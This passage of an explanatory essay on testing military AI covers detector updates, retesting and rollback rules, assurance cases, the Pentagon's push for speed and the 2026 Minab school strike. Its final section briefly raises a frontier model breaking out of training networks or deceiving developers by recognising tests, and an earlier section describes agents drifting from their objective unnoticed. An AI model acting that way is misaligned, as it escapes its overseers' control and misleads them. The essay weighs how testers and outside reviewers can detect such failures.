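| In the open (900 vehicles) | 18 | 48 |
| Under trees (100 vehicles) | 32 | 2 |
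| Total | 50 | 50 |

Recall is 95% for both, so a tester who looks only at the total would report no change. But the analyst has learned to trust the old detector in the open and to search wooded pictures herself. If she finds half the missed vehicles wherever she searches, and leaving aside any real alarms she rejects, she and the old detector together miss 18 vehicles in the open and 16 in the woods, or 34 in total. With the new detector and the same habits, they miss 48 + 1 = 49. If she searched the open ground instead, they would miss only 24 + 2 = 26. The update could help her, but it will make her results worse until she learns that most of the detector's misses are now in the open.

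Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, measure this kind of change with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right

For the detector, C is 920/950, or about 97%. New misses can be harmful even when C is this high, so testers should also look at where they occur. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) uses the term "new mistake" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong.

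To find out whether new mistakes affect people, Bansal and colleagues had online workers play a game in which an AI labelled objects as defective or not. Players earned four cents for accepting a right label and lost 16 for accepting a wrong one. Instead of accepting a label, they could choose a perfect answer that earned nothing. Since the AI was right 80% of the time, accepting every label earned nothing on average, and players made money only by learning when the AI failed, which might be on every blue square, for example.

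Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised the AI's accuracy to 85%. For some players, the update only removed mistakes, and their results improved. Their AI might now fail only on small blue squares, for example. For others, the update also introduced new mistakes. These players had to learn the AI's weaknesses again, so they did worse than players whose AI had received no update.

The game was artificial, but players saw the result of every decision immediately. A drone analyst may not hear about a missed vehicle for months, so she could keep her outdated habits much longer than the players did.

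Retraining can produce many new mistakes. Bansal and colleagues trained one model on 200 examples and another on 5,000 to predict which hospital patients would die. With one common method, the second model was clearly better at ranking patients by risk, but it was wrong in 60% of the cases that the first had got right, which gives a compatibility score of 40%. This figure is not typical of updates to mature systems, because a model trained on 200 examples is an unusually poor starting point. Across three prediction tasks and two methods, the scores ranged from 40% to 76%.

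Developers can discourage new mistakes during training. Bansal and colleagues add a term to the loss, the number that training tries to reduce:

new loss = ordinary loss + λ × (loss on examples that the old model got right)

With λ = 1, an error on one of those examples counts double. A larger λ generally makes the new model more compatible and less accurate. In the experiments, developers could often gain some compatibility while losing little accuracy, but high compatibility required a large loss. Compatibility would also be a poor aim if the old model's correct answers had depended on the wrong features, such as tyre tracks.

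Telling users about the update is easier. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) reviews earlier research which found that people often keep trusting a system after an update has made it worse, and that even a simple notice can help repair trust after failures. But the analyst has reason to trust the detector less on open ground, where it now misses 48 of 900 vehicles instead of 18. A useful notice would include both this change and the detector's large improvement under trees.

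### Which tests to repeat

Evidence remains valid after an update if the claim it supports doesn't depend on anything that changed. A new model doesn't change the drone's wings, so old results on how the drone flies still hold. Results on battery life may not, because a larger model can use more power. In the invented case, all four kinds of test need to be repeated at least in part.

| Test | What to repeat | What usually survives |
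|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | All measurements, for each condition as well as overall | The task statement and checked labels |
| Human-machine | Reliance on alarms and search habits | Findings about the screen, if it looks the same |
| Systems-integration | Speed, power use and the number of alarms sent over the radio link | Radio range and map formats |
| Operational | A short trial where the mistakes have moved, which here means open ground | Results on the drone's flight and the list of tricks that opponents tried |

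Testers should repeat the whole algorithm test because retraining can change any output. CDAO recommends connecting test software to the tools developers use for training, so that the test plan runs automatically and each result stays linked to a model version. Human-machine tests take longer, and they need analysts who used the old detector, because newcomers don't have the outdated habits that make the update dangerous.

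Weekly updates would make this impossible to sustain, and the Pentagon's aim of adopting new commercial models within 30 days of their release adds to the time pressure. One answer is to collect changes and release them together. Porter and colleagues recommend this for systems that learn from experience in the field, since otherwise each unit's system would develop its own strengths and weaknesses. They also want the amount of retesting to depend on risk, but they saw no clear way to make retesting thorough, cheap and quick.

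They suggest preparing for sensor changes before the purchase. During the original tests, testers would replace a sensor, measure how far performance falls, and record how much time, data and computing it takes to restore it. A detector with 96% recall that needs 20,000 labelled pictures for each new camera might be a worse buy than one with 95% recall that needs 1,000.

Even an unchanged system may need another test when new systems are introduced around it. Porter and colleagues warn that a new autonomous system can alter the behaviour of older ones nearby. They propose a regular joint exercise that would include systems already in service.

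### Rollback, restriction and recertification

When performance falls, a unit can restrict how it uses the system, or engineers can restore an earlier version. After a major change, officials may need to recertify the system, which means approving it again on new evidence. These decisions are easier if somebody has written the rules for them in advance.

The Pentagon's guidance mostly asks programmes to write such rules themselves. In slides from February 2024, CDAO warned that "T&E [test and evaluation] cannot stop at deployment", but the slides don't specify how far performance must fall before a model is withdrawn, or who decides. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* asks whether an organisation has clear indicators for retiring a capability, but leaves the organisation to choose them. The Tradewind AI toolkit likewise tells programmes to set up procedures for dealing with drift.

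For the invented detector, the rules might look like this:

| Finding | Response | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 90 of 100 known vehicles found in one week | Restriction: analysts search every picture themselves | The analysts' commander |
| The same result two weeks running, and the previous version does better on the same pictures | Rollback to that version | The programme manager, with advice from testers |
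| A new model, sensor or kind of mission | Recertification before normal use | The official who approved the first release, using evidence from outside testers |

At 95% recall, a bad week happens by chance about once in 90 weeks, but the probability that two given consecutive weeks are both bad is only about 1 in 7,500. A restriction is easy to reverse, so the commander can impose it on weak evidence without waiting for the developer. Someone else should agree before the commander lifts it, because a busy unit will want its alarms back.

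Rolling back to the old model helps only if the update caused the problem. Engineers can check this by running both versions on the same recent pictures. If both do badly, the likely cause is a change in conditions, such as autumn or a dirty lens, and the old model won't help. The old model may also be unable to process pictures from a new camera, so engineers should practise the rollback before they need it.

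A rollback is another update for the analyst. The old detector's 30 extra misses under trees return, perhaps just after she has learned to concentrate on open ground. She needs the same kind of notice as before, with the figures reversed.

### Agents that change without an update

All these rules depend on someone knowing that the system has changed. An AI agent with a lasting memory can behave differently from one week to the next even if its model and software stay the same. This matters more now that armed forces are buying agents for command. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and present options to commanders.

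Two months later, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how well existing tests suit such agents. The researchers screened 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO organisations, and extracted 240 testing practices. They counted a practice only if the source gave enough detail to identify what testers examined, at what stage and against what criterion. They also interviewed a dozen people for 30 to 60 minutes each. They then worked out what each method assumes about the system under test and compared those assumptions with the properties of agents.

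They identified eight assumptions that agents weaken, including that test evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change to the system. In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a picture of activity at sea and hands it from one watch officer to the next without marking which parts are real observations and which are its own inferences. The inferences affect what the agent does later, but the software version hasn't changed, so nothing prompts a new test.

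Richard and colleagues found monitoring more mature for data than for the behaviour of agents. Existing practice is to repeat tests after a declared software release, but it includes no method for setting a new baseline when behaviour has changed in service without a change in configuration. There is also no accepted test for whether an agent has kept to its objective. An agent may change its priorities because of new intelligence or because it has misunderstood the commander, and an outside observer may not be able to tell which.

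Testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved agent and give it a sample of the requests that the working agent receives. Agents often vary from run to run, so testers should also run the frozen copy twice. If the working agent and the frozen copy give different answers to 12% of the requests, and the frozen copy's two runs differ on 8%, only the remaining four percentage points suggest that the working agent has changed. Testers would still have to judge whether the change is bad, because an agent that remembers last week's sightings ought to answer some questions differently.

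To find the cause, testers can change one group of memories at a time while keeping everything else fixed. If a false memory is responsible, deleting it from one agent may not be enough, because other agents may have copied it or acted on it. Richard and colleagues therefore want evidence that a correction reaches every affected part of the system in time for the mission. If there is no such evidence, they recommend setting conditions under which approval expires and making a named person or office responsible for the remaining uncertainty.

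Other industries have ways to organise this. One is a change-control plan, in which a regulator approves a limited range of future modifications in advance. For the hypothetical detector, officials might allow retraining on new pictures without full recertification, as long as recall does not fall by more than two points in any listed condition. Richard and colleagues warn that methods from other fields remain untested in military command.

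The review is better evidence about published practice than about what testers do. Classified programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and skilled testers may use methods that nobody has written down. Richard and colleagues mostly inferred the weaknesses from descriptions of the agents and the methods, and they ran no tests on agents.

The interviews can't fill this gap, because the researchers chose the participants through personal relationships. Professional acquaintances often share the same worries, and a tester who thinks current methods work well may be less likely to know someone writing about those methods' failings. The participants also spoke anonymously, so readers cannot judge whose experience is missing. This affects the conclusions less than it might, because the interviews only supplemented the documents. A fairer sample would be drawn at random from staff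 lists at several test organisations and would include some people whose programmes already retest agents in service.

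## How much evidence is needed before fielding

By the time officials decide whether to field the invented vehicle detector, testers can give them a recall figure for the model, acceptance rates for the analysts, a delivery rate for the radio link and a count from a field trial. These results measure different things under different conditions, so averaging them would make no sense. An assurance case connects them in an argument. It breaks a claim about one particular use into smaller claims, each with evidence attached, and lists assumptions and doubts so that a reviewer knows where to look for mistakes.

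### An assurance case for the detector

Suppose officials have to decide whether to field the detector after the first small field trial, in which an analyst using it found 16 of 20 hidden vehicles. They want to claim that ordinary analysts using the detector will find at least 75% of vehicles in daylight over snow-free farmland and forest.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
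| The model recognises vehicles in such pictures | It found 950 of 1,000 marked vehicles | It found only 68 of the 100 under trees |
| Analysts confirm the real alarms | They accepted 90% of them | They may accept fewer at the end of a long shift |
| Pictures reach the analyst | Four links that each deliver 98% of the time give about 92% | Heat could affect all four links at once |
| The whole system works in the field | The analyst found 16 of 20 hidden vehicles | The 95% interval runs from 58% to 92% |

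An analyst can confirm a vehicle only if its picture arrives and the model raises an alarm, so multiplying the rates from the first three claims gives the overall rate. The earlier tests predicted a rate of 79%. The field trial tested all three steps together and measured 80%, close to the prediction.

The model's recall is the weakest part of the argument, because only one in ten test vehicles stood under trees. The claim covers farmland and forest but doesn't specify the proportion of each. If half the vehicles are under trees, the model's recall falls to 83% and the prediction for the whole system to about 69%. The claim holds only if at most about a quarter of the vehicles are under trees. Every result in the table is correct, but the argument assumes that the mission will have roughly the same mix of terrain as the test pictures. A team that tested only one part of the system could easily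 miss this assumption.

Officials could narrow the claim to open ground, where the chain predicts about 81%, and keep the detector out of forests for now. That would require no more testing, but units in forests would have to work without it.

Long arguments need stronger evidence for each step. If a case depends on ten claims and testers are 95% sure of each, the chance that all ten are true could be as low as 50%. With 20 such claims, it could be as low as zero. An independent check on the whole system, such as a field trial, is valuable partly because it doesn't depend on every step of the argument.

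The people who write an assurance case often want the system approved, so somebody else should try to break it. That reviewer needs access to the system's decision software and data. Porter and colleagues want testers to have rights to both, because commercial secrecy had already kept testers from seeing inside several systems. More basically, an office can't demand an assurance case for an AI system it doesn't know about. Porter and colleagues report that when JAIC asked the Pentagon's programmes whether they involved AI, none replied, although JAIC itself had counted several hundred that did.

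The way testers present the evidence matters too. Freeman and Kerr (2023), in *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)*, describe a small pilot experiment in which people who were not AI experts chose between image classifiers with known faults. Participants saw the same performance figures, along with one of two displays of the models' behaviour. They said they had relied on the figures, yet they chose the right model more often when the display was a Mistake Structure Matrix than when it was the alternative. The sample was too small to settle which display is better, but the result is a reason to test the summary page on the officials who will read it.

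### Counting earlier results at a discount

The first field trial was realistic but very small. Suppose testers also have a simulator trial in which analysts using the detector found 171 of 200 vehicles, or 85.5%. Testers would waste evidence if they ignored this trial, but if they pooled it with the field trial, they would give a simulated vehicle the same weight as a real one that a crew is trying to hide.

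A power prior lets testers count the earlier data at a discount. It uses the likelihood, which measures how well each possible success rate fits the data. Testers raise the likelihood of the earlier data to a power a, between 0 and 1:

updated belief ∝ likelihood of field data × (likelihood of simulator data)ᵃ × starting belief

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". When testers count hits and misses, the power simply multiplies the number of earlier trials. With a flat prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely at the start, the estimate is

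(1 + 16 + 171a) / (2 + 20 + 200a)

| Weight a | Simulator trials counted | Estimate | 95% interval | Chance that the rate is at least 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77% | 58% to 92% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 81% | 68% to 91% | 85% |
| 1 | 200 | 85% | 80% to 89% | Over 99.9% |

The estimate moves by only eight points, but the apparent strength of the case for fielding changes enough to reverse the decision. Given the same test results, an official who wants to be 95% sure would refuse the detector at a weight of 0.1 and approve it at a weight of 1.

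The weight is a judgement about how closely the simulator resembles the field. Testers might ask whether the simulated radio link lost any pictures, whether anyone hid the simulated vehicles, and whether the analysts had other work to do. Two sensible people could agree on the answers and still choose different weights, such as 0.1 and 0.3. The results don't show which weight is right, because the difference between 80% in the field and 85.5% in the simulator could easily be due to chance. Testers should therefore choose the weight before the field trial and publish the estimate for several weights.

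Giving unrealistic data a low weight reduces their influence but doesn't correct them. Testers should first correct for the differences they know how to correct, and use the low weight to account for the rest. For example, if they know that the simulator delivered every picture and the real chain delivers 92%, correcting for this lowers the simulator's result from 85.5% to about 79%. The combined estimate at a weight of 0.1 then drops from 81% to 78%.

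If the analyst had found only 10 of 20 vehicles, the field trial alone would give an estimate of 50%. Counting the simulator data in full would raise it to 82%, and the claim would still seem safe.

Freeman and Kerr describe work on these methods for the Pentagon's operational test office, using developmental and operational data on the Stryker, an armoured vehicle. One version, the normalized power prior, estimates the weight from the data, which requires fewer assumptions from testers but much more computing. Another approach fits one model to all the data and can include a rule such as "reliability is lower in operational tests than in developmental ones". The researchers also applied Bayesian methods during a test to see whether the vehicle had already met or failed its requirement. They used the Stryker data to work out how many fewer miles each variant could have been driven.

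Officials have no formula for how sure they must be before fielding a system. A detector that sorts old pictures needs less evidence than one whose reports go straight to artillery. Since 2025, the Pentagon's leaders have argued that waiting for evidence is itself dangerous.

### The Pentagon's case for speed

In an AI strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins" and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. Alignment usually means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people want from it.

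Hegseth told CDAO to get the newest commercial models to military users within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. His reason was that the department cannot work with models that are months or years old. A long test does leave users with an older model, because newer versions come out while it runs.

He also listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with security authorisations, contracting and hiring. A new Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. It cannot abolish the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a post Congress created by law, but it could probably waive parts of the department's manual on operational tests of AI, which is not a statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying the department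 now treats such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

The strategy relies heavily on learning from use. Hegseth wants operators to have AI tools early, give feedback within days, and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Some of the best evidence from field trials supports him. For example, live use exposed AI Consult's slow responses, and the Marines needed a day to defeat the Squad X sensor. Porter and colleagues, who are testers, warned in 2020 that the military would keep buying AI whether or not good test methods existed. They proposed measuring how quickly opponents find ways to exploit a system and how quickly its developers can respond.

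A common argument for speed is that delay leads to deaths, because soldiers must fight without a tool that could protect them. This is a serious argument if the tool works, though Hegseth's memorandum does not make it or estimate the harm from delay. Delay also postpones more routine benefits. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* gives the examples of drafting contracts in hours instead of weeks and predicting when equipment will need maintenance. A person can usually correct a bad draft contract before it does any harm, so these uses need much less evidence than choosing targets.

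People learn from using a tool only about the errors that somebody notices, and a drone analyst may never hear about a vehicle she missed. Hegseth ordered CDAO to create measures of usage and "mission impact", and to base future funding mainly on them. Usage is a poor guide to quality because it also rises when people rely on a tool too much. Mission impact would be a far better measure, but testers can estimate it only if they know what would have happened without the tool.

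### The case for testing first

Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, agree that many of the old barriers deserved to go, but object that the Pentagon removed rules without putting in place the staff, computing power and test methods to replace them. They want to speed up security authorisation, which can take 12 to 18 months and checks whether software endangers the network. They would still require a separate evaluation of what a model can do, however fast authorisation becomes.

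Kane and Chaudhry argue that rushed evaluation defeats the purpose of rapid fielding. If nobody knows how a model fails, operators will discover its failures at work, stop trusting it and go back to their old methods. They also fear that people will trust language models too much, because fluent, precise recommendations can lead people to accept wrong ones. On one benchmark, leading models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions.

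The two fears are compatible, because some users may trust a model too much and others too little. But they make the argument hard to disprove, since both using the tool and avoiding it can be taken as signs of trouble. Testers could settle the question for a particular tool by measuring how much its users over-rely or under-rely on it.

In May 2025 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the Pentagon's operational test office roughly in half and allowed seven days to carry out the change. The office later removed nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The Stimson Center's *Gutting Military Testing Office May Be the Deadliest Move Yet* gives the new limits as 30 civilians and 15 military staff, with no contractor support. Hegseth's order aimed to save $300 million and remove functions that were redundant or not required by law. The Stimson Center expected faulty weapons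 to cost far more than that sum.

The cuts left the office with fewer people to review tests, but they don't show how much worse the tests became. A programme that leaves the oversight list may still run good tests, but it loses an independent reviewer, which matters most when its managers are under pressure to meet a deadline.

Kane and Chaudhry say that the Pentagon now depends on suppliers' own benchmarks. They report that Congress authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to oversee AI, and that the department missed the deadline for all three, as well as its July 2026 deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. If so, removing barriers was not enough to deliver those projects on time. In March 2026 the department asked industry for a shared test system, which could fill part of the gap in testing if it works.

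Their most striking figure comes from 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, in which Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting software, identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The software and the analysts were scored separately, so the results don't show how well analysts perform with Maven. They are also two years old. The better argument is that nobody outside the programme can say whether the gap has closed, because the Pentagon has published no newer result.

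They work in AI policy, Chaudhry at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI safety. They recommend more money for the kind of work their field does, which is a reason to check their facts, just as one would check those of a supplier who argued for faster purchases.

### What the dispute depends on

A simple calculation shows why reasonable people can disagree about speed. Suppose a system would save one life a month, and testing it would take six months. Waiting then costs six lives. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the system has a hidden fault that would kill 40 people before anyone fixed it, and that the test would reveal such a fault three times in four. Testing first saves

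0.10 × 0.75 × 40, or three lives

on average, so fielding the system at once is better. If the chance of a hidden fault is 30%, testing saves nine lives, and waiting is better.

Both sides could accept this arithmetic and still disagree about the numbers. The chance of a fault is a guess until somebody looks for one, and the benefit is uncertain too. If the system doesn't save anyone, waiting does no harm. People harmed by a mistake also count, and they may be civilians who gain nothing from the system. Releasing the system in steps can improve the tradeoff, because a fault then harms fewer people.

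The Defense Science Board's *Report on Test and Evaluation* (2024) offers a way to reduce the conflict. Congress had requested the study to find ways to make testing faster and more efficient. The board agreed with the advocates of speed that the existing testing process was under strain, and that people learn a great deal about a system after its official tests end. It proposed continuing to test systems during training and operations, and continuously assessing what opponents can do.

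To the board, however, continuous testing meant more testing capacity, including better test sites, digital models of systems and a trained workforce. It also wanted test methods to develop alongside new technologies, so that testers are ready when a product arrives. Testers can meet a 30-day deadline much more easily if they already have a secret test set, a group of ordinary users and a simulator checked against real flights. If they start building these when a model comes out, they will probably have to skip something.

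Even with continuous testing, somebody still has to judge when the evidence is good enough for the first real use. In war, that judgement can affect thousands of strikes within days.

### AI in the 2026 Iran campaign

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, publicly confirmed the use of "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift large amounts of data. According to Kane and Chaudhry, Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude, through Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets that day. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) reports that Cooper said people kept the final authority over what to attack.

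On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military investigation had found US forces likely responsible, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). Democratic senators called for the findings in July. By late September the Pentagon had not released them, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

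*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawn from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's investigation. They said the school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound, and the main intelligence database still listed it as a military site. An analyst had noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Planners entered the site into Maven with other possible targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day.

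Preparing such a list had once taken staff hours, but with Maven much of the work took several minutes. The officials said some staff relied on the software too much and expected it to flag outdated information. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir, which makes Maven, said that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said that after the strike the company added functions that check for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target.

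The Pentagon had also cut the staff who assess danger to civilians. Central Command's team shrank from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site. These reviews were routine but not required, and nobody knows whether one would have prevented the strike.

The error was already in the records that people gave the software, and the evidence does not establish that an AI model mistook the school for a military building or decided to attack it. In August, Kane and Chaudhry concluded that the evidence pointed to broader targeting failures rather than a distinct AI error. The officials' September account is consistent with that but adds a fault in how people used the software. Unless the Pentagon publishes its investigation, outsiders cannot check how much each failure contributed.

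If the officials are right about what staff expected of Maven, a human-machine test could have looked for the problem. Testers could collect 59 sites whose purpose has changed, put the outdated records among genuine targets in an exercise, and ask ordinary staff to review the list at wartime speed, some with Maven and some without. If those with Maven caught all 59, testers could be 95% confident that such staff miss fewer than 5% of similar errors. If they missed 20 and those without it missed five, the software would be making people less careful. None of the published accounts mentions such a test.

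The strike alone cannot show whether Maven's tests were good or bad. Suppose a targeting process makes one fatal mistake per 1,000 targets on average. It would process 1,000 targets without a fatal mistake about 37% of the time, and a much worse process might also go a day without one. A careful test could have found the weakness, and a commander could have accepted the risk anyway. To judge the testing, an investigator would need the test plans, the results and the warnings that commanders received.

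On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that involve AI, because AI may produce recommendations faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Kane and Chaudhry cite a report by +972 Magazine on Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Reviewers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision, and officers put the error rate at 10%. Israel's military disputes parts of the report.

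A rule that a person must approve every strike needs its own evidence in an assurance case. The case needs a claim that testers can check, such as "Officers reject at least 95% of wrong targets when they have 20 seconds for each", because "An officer approves each target" only describes a procedure. If the claim proves false, officials can allow more time or reduce the number of targets.

### A safety case before training continues

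In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a similar requirement for AI developers. They would need a safety case to continue frontier training runs, which produce the most capable models. A safety case is an assurance case whose main claim is that something is safe enough.

The decision would come much earlier than the Pentagon's decision to field a system. A partly trained model has no product around it and no ordinary users, so operational testing is impossible. The evidence would have to come mostly from tests of the model and the computers that hold it. One claim might be that the model cannot reach outside networks during training, which engineers can test by trying to break out themselves. Another possible claim, that the model does not deceive its developers, is much harder to support if the model can recognise tests.

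Developers also have a strong interest in continuing a training run. If the company that pays for the run also writes the safety case and decides whether it is good enough, the safety case has the same weakness as a supplier's own benchmark. An outside reviewer could correct this only with access to the model and the authority to stop the run.
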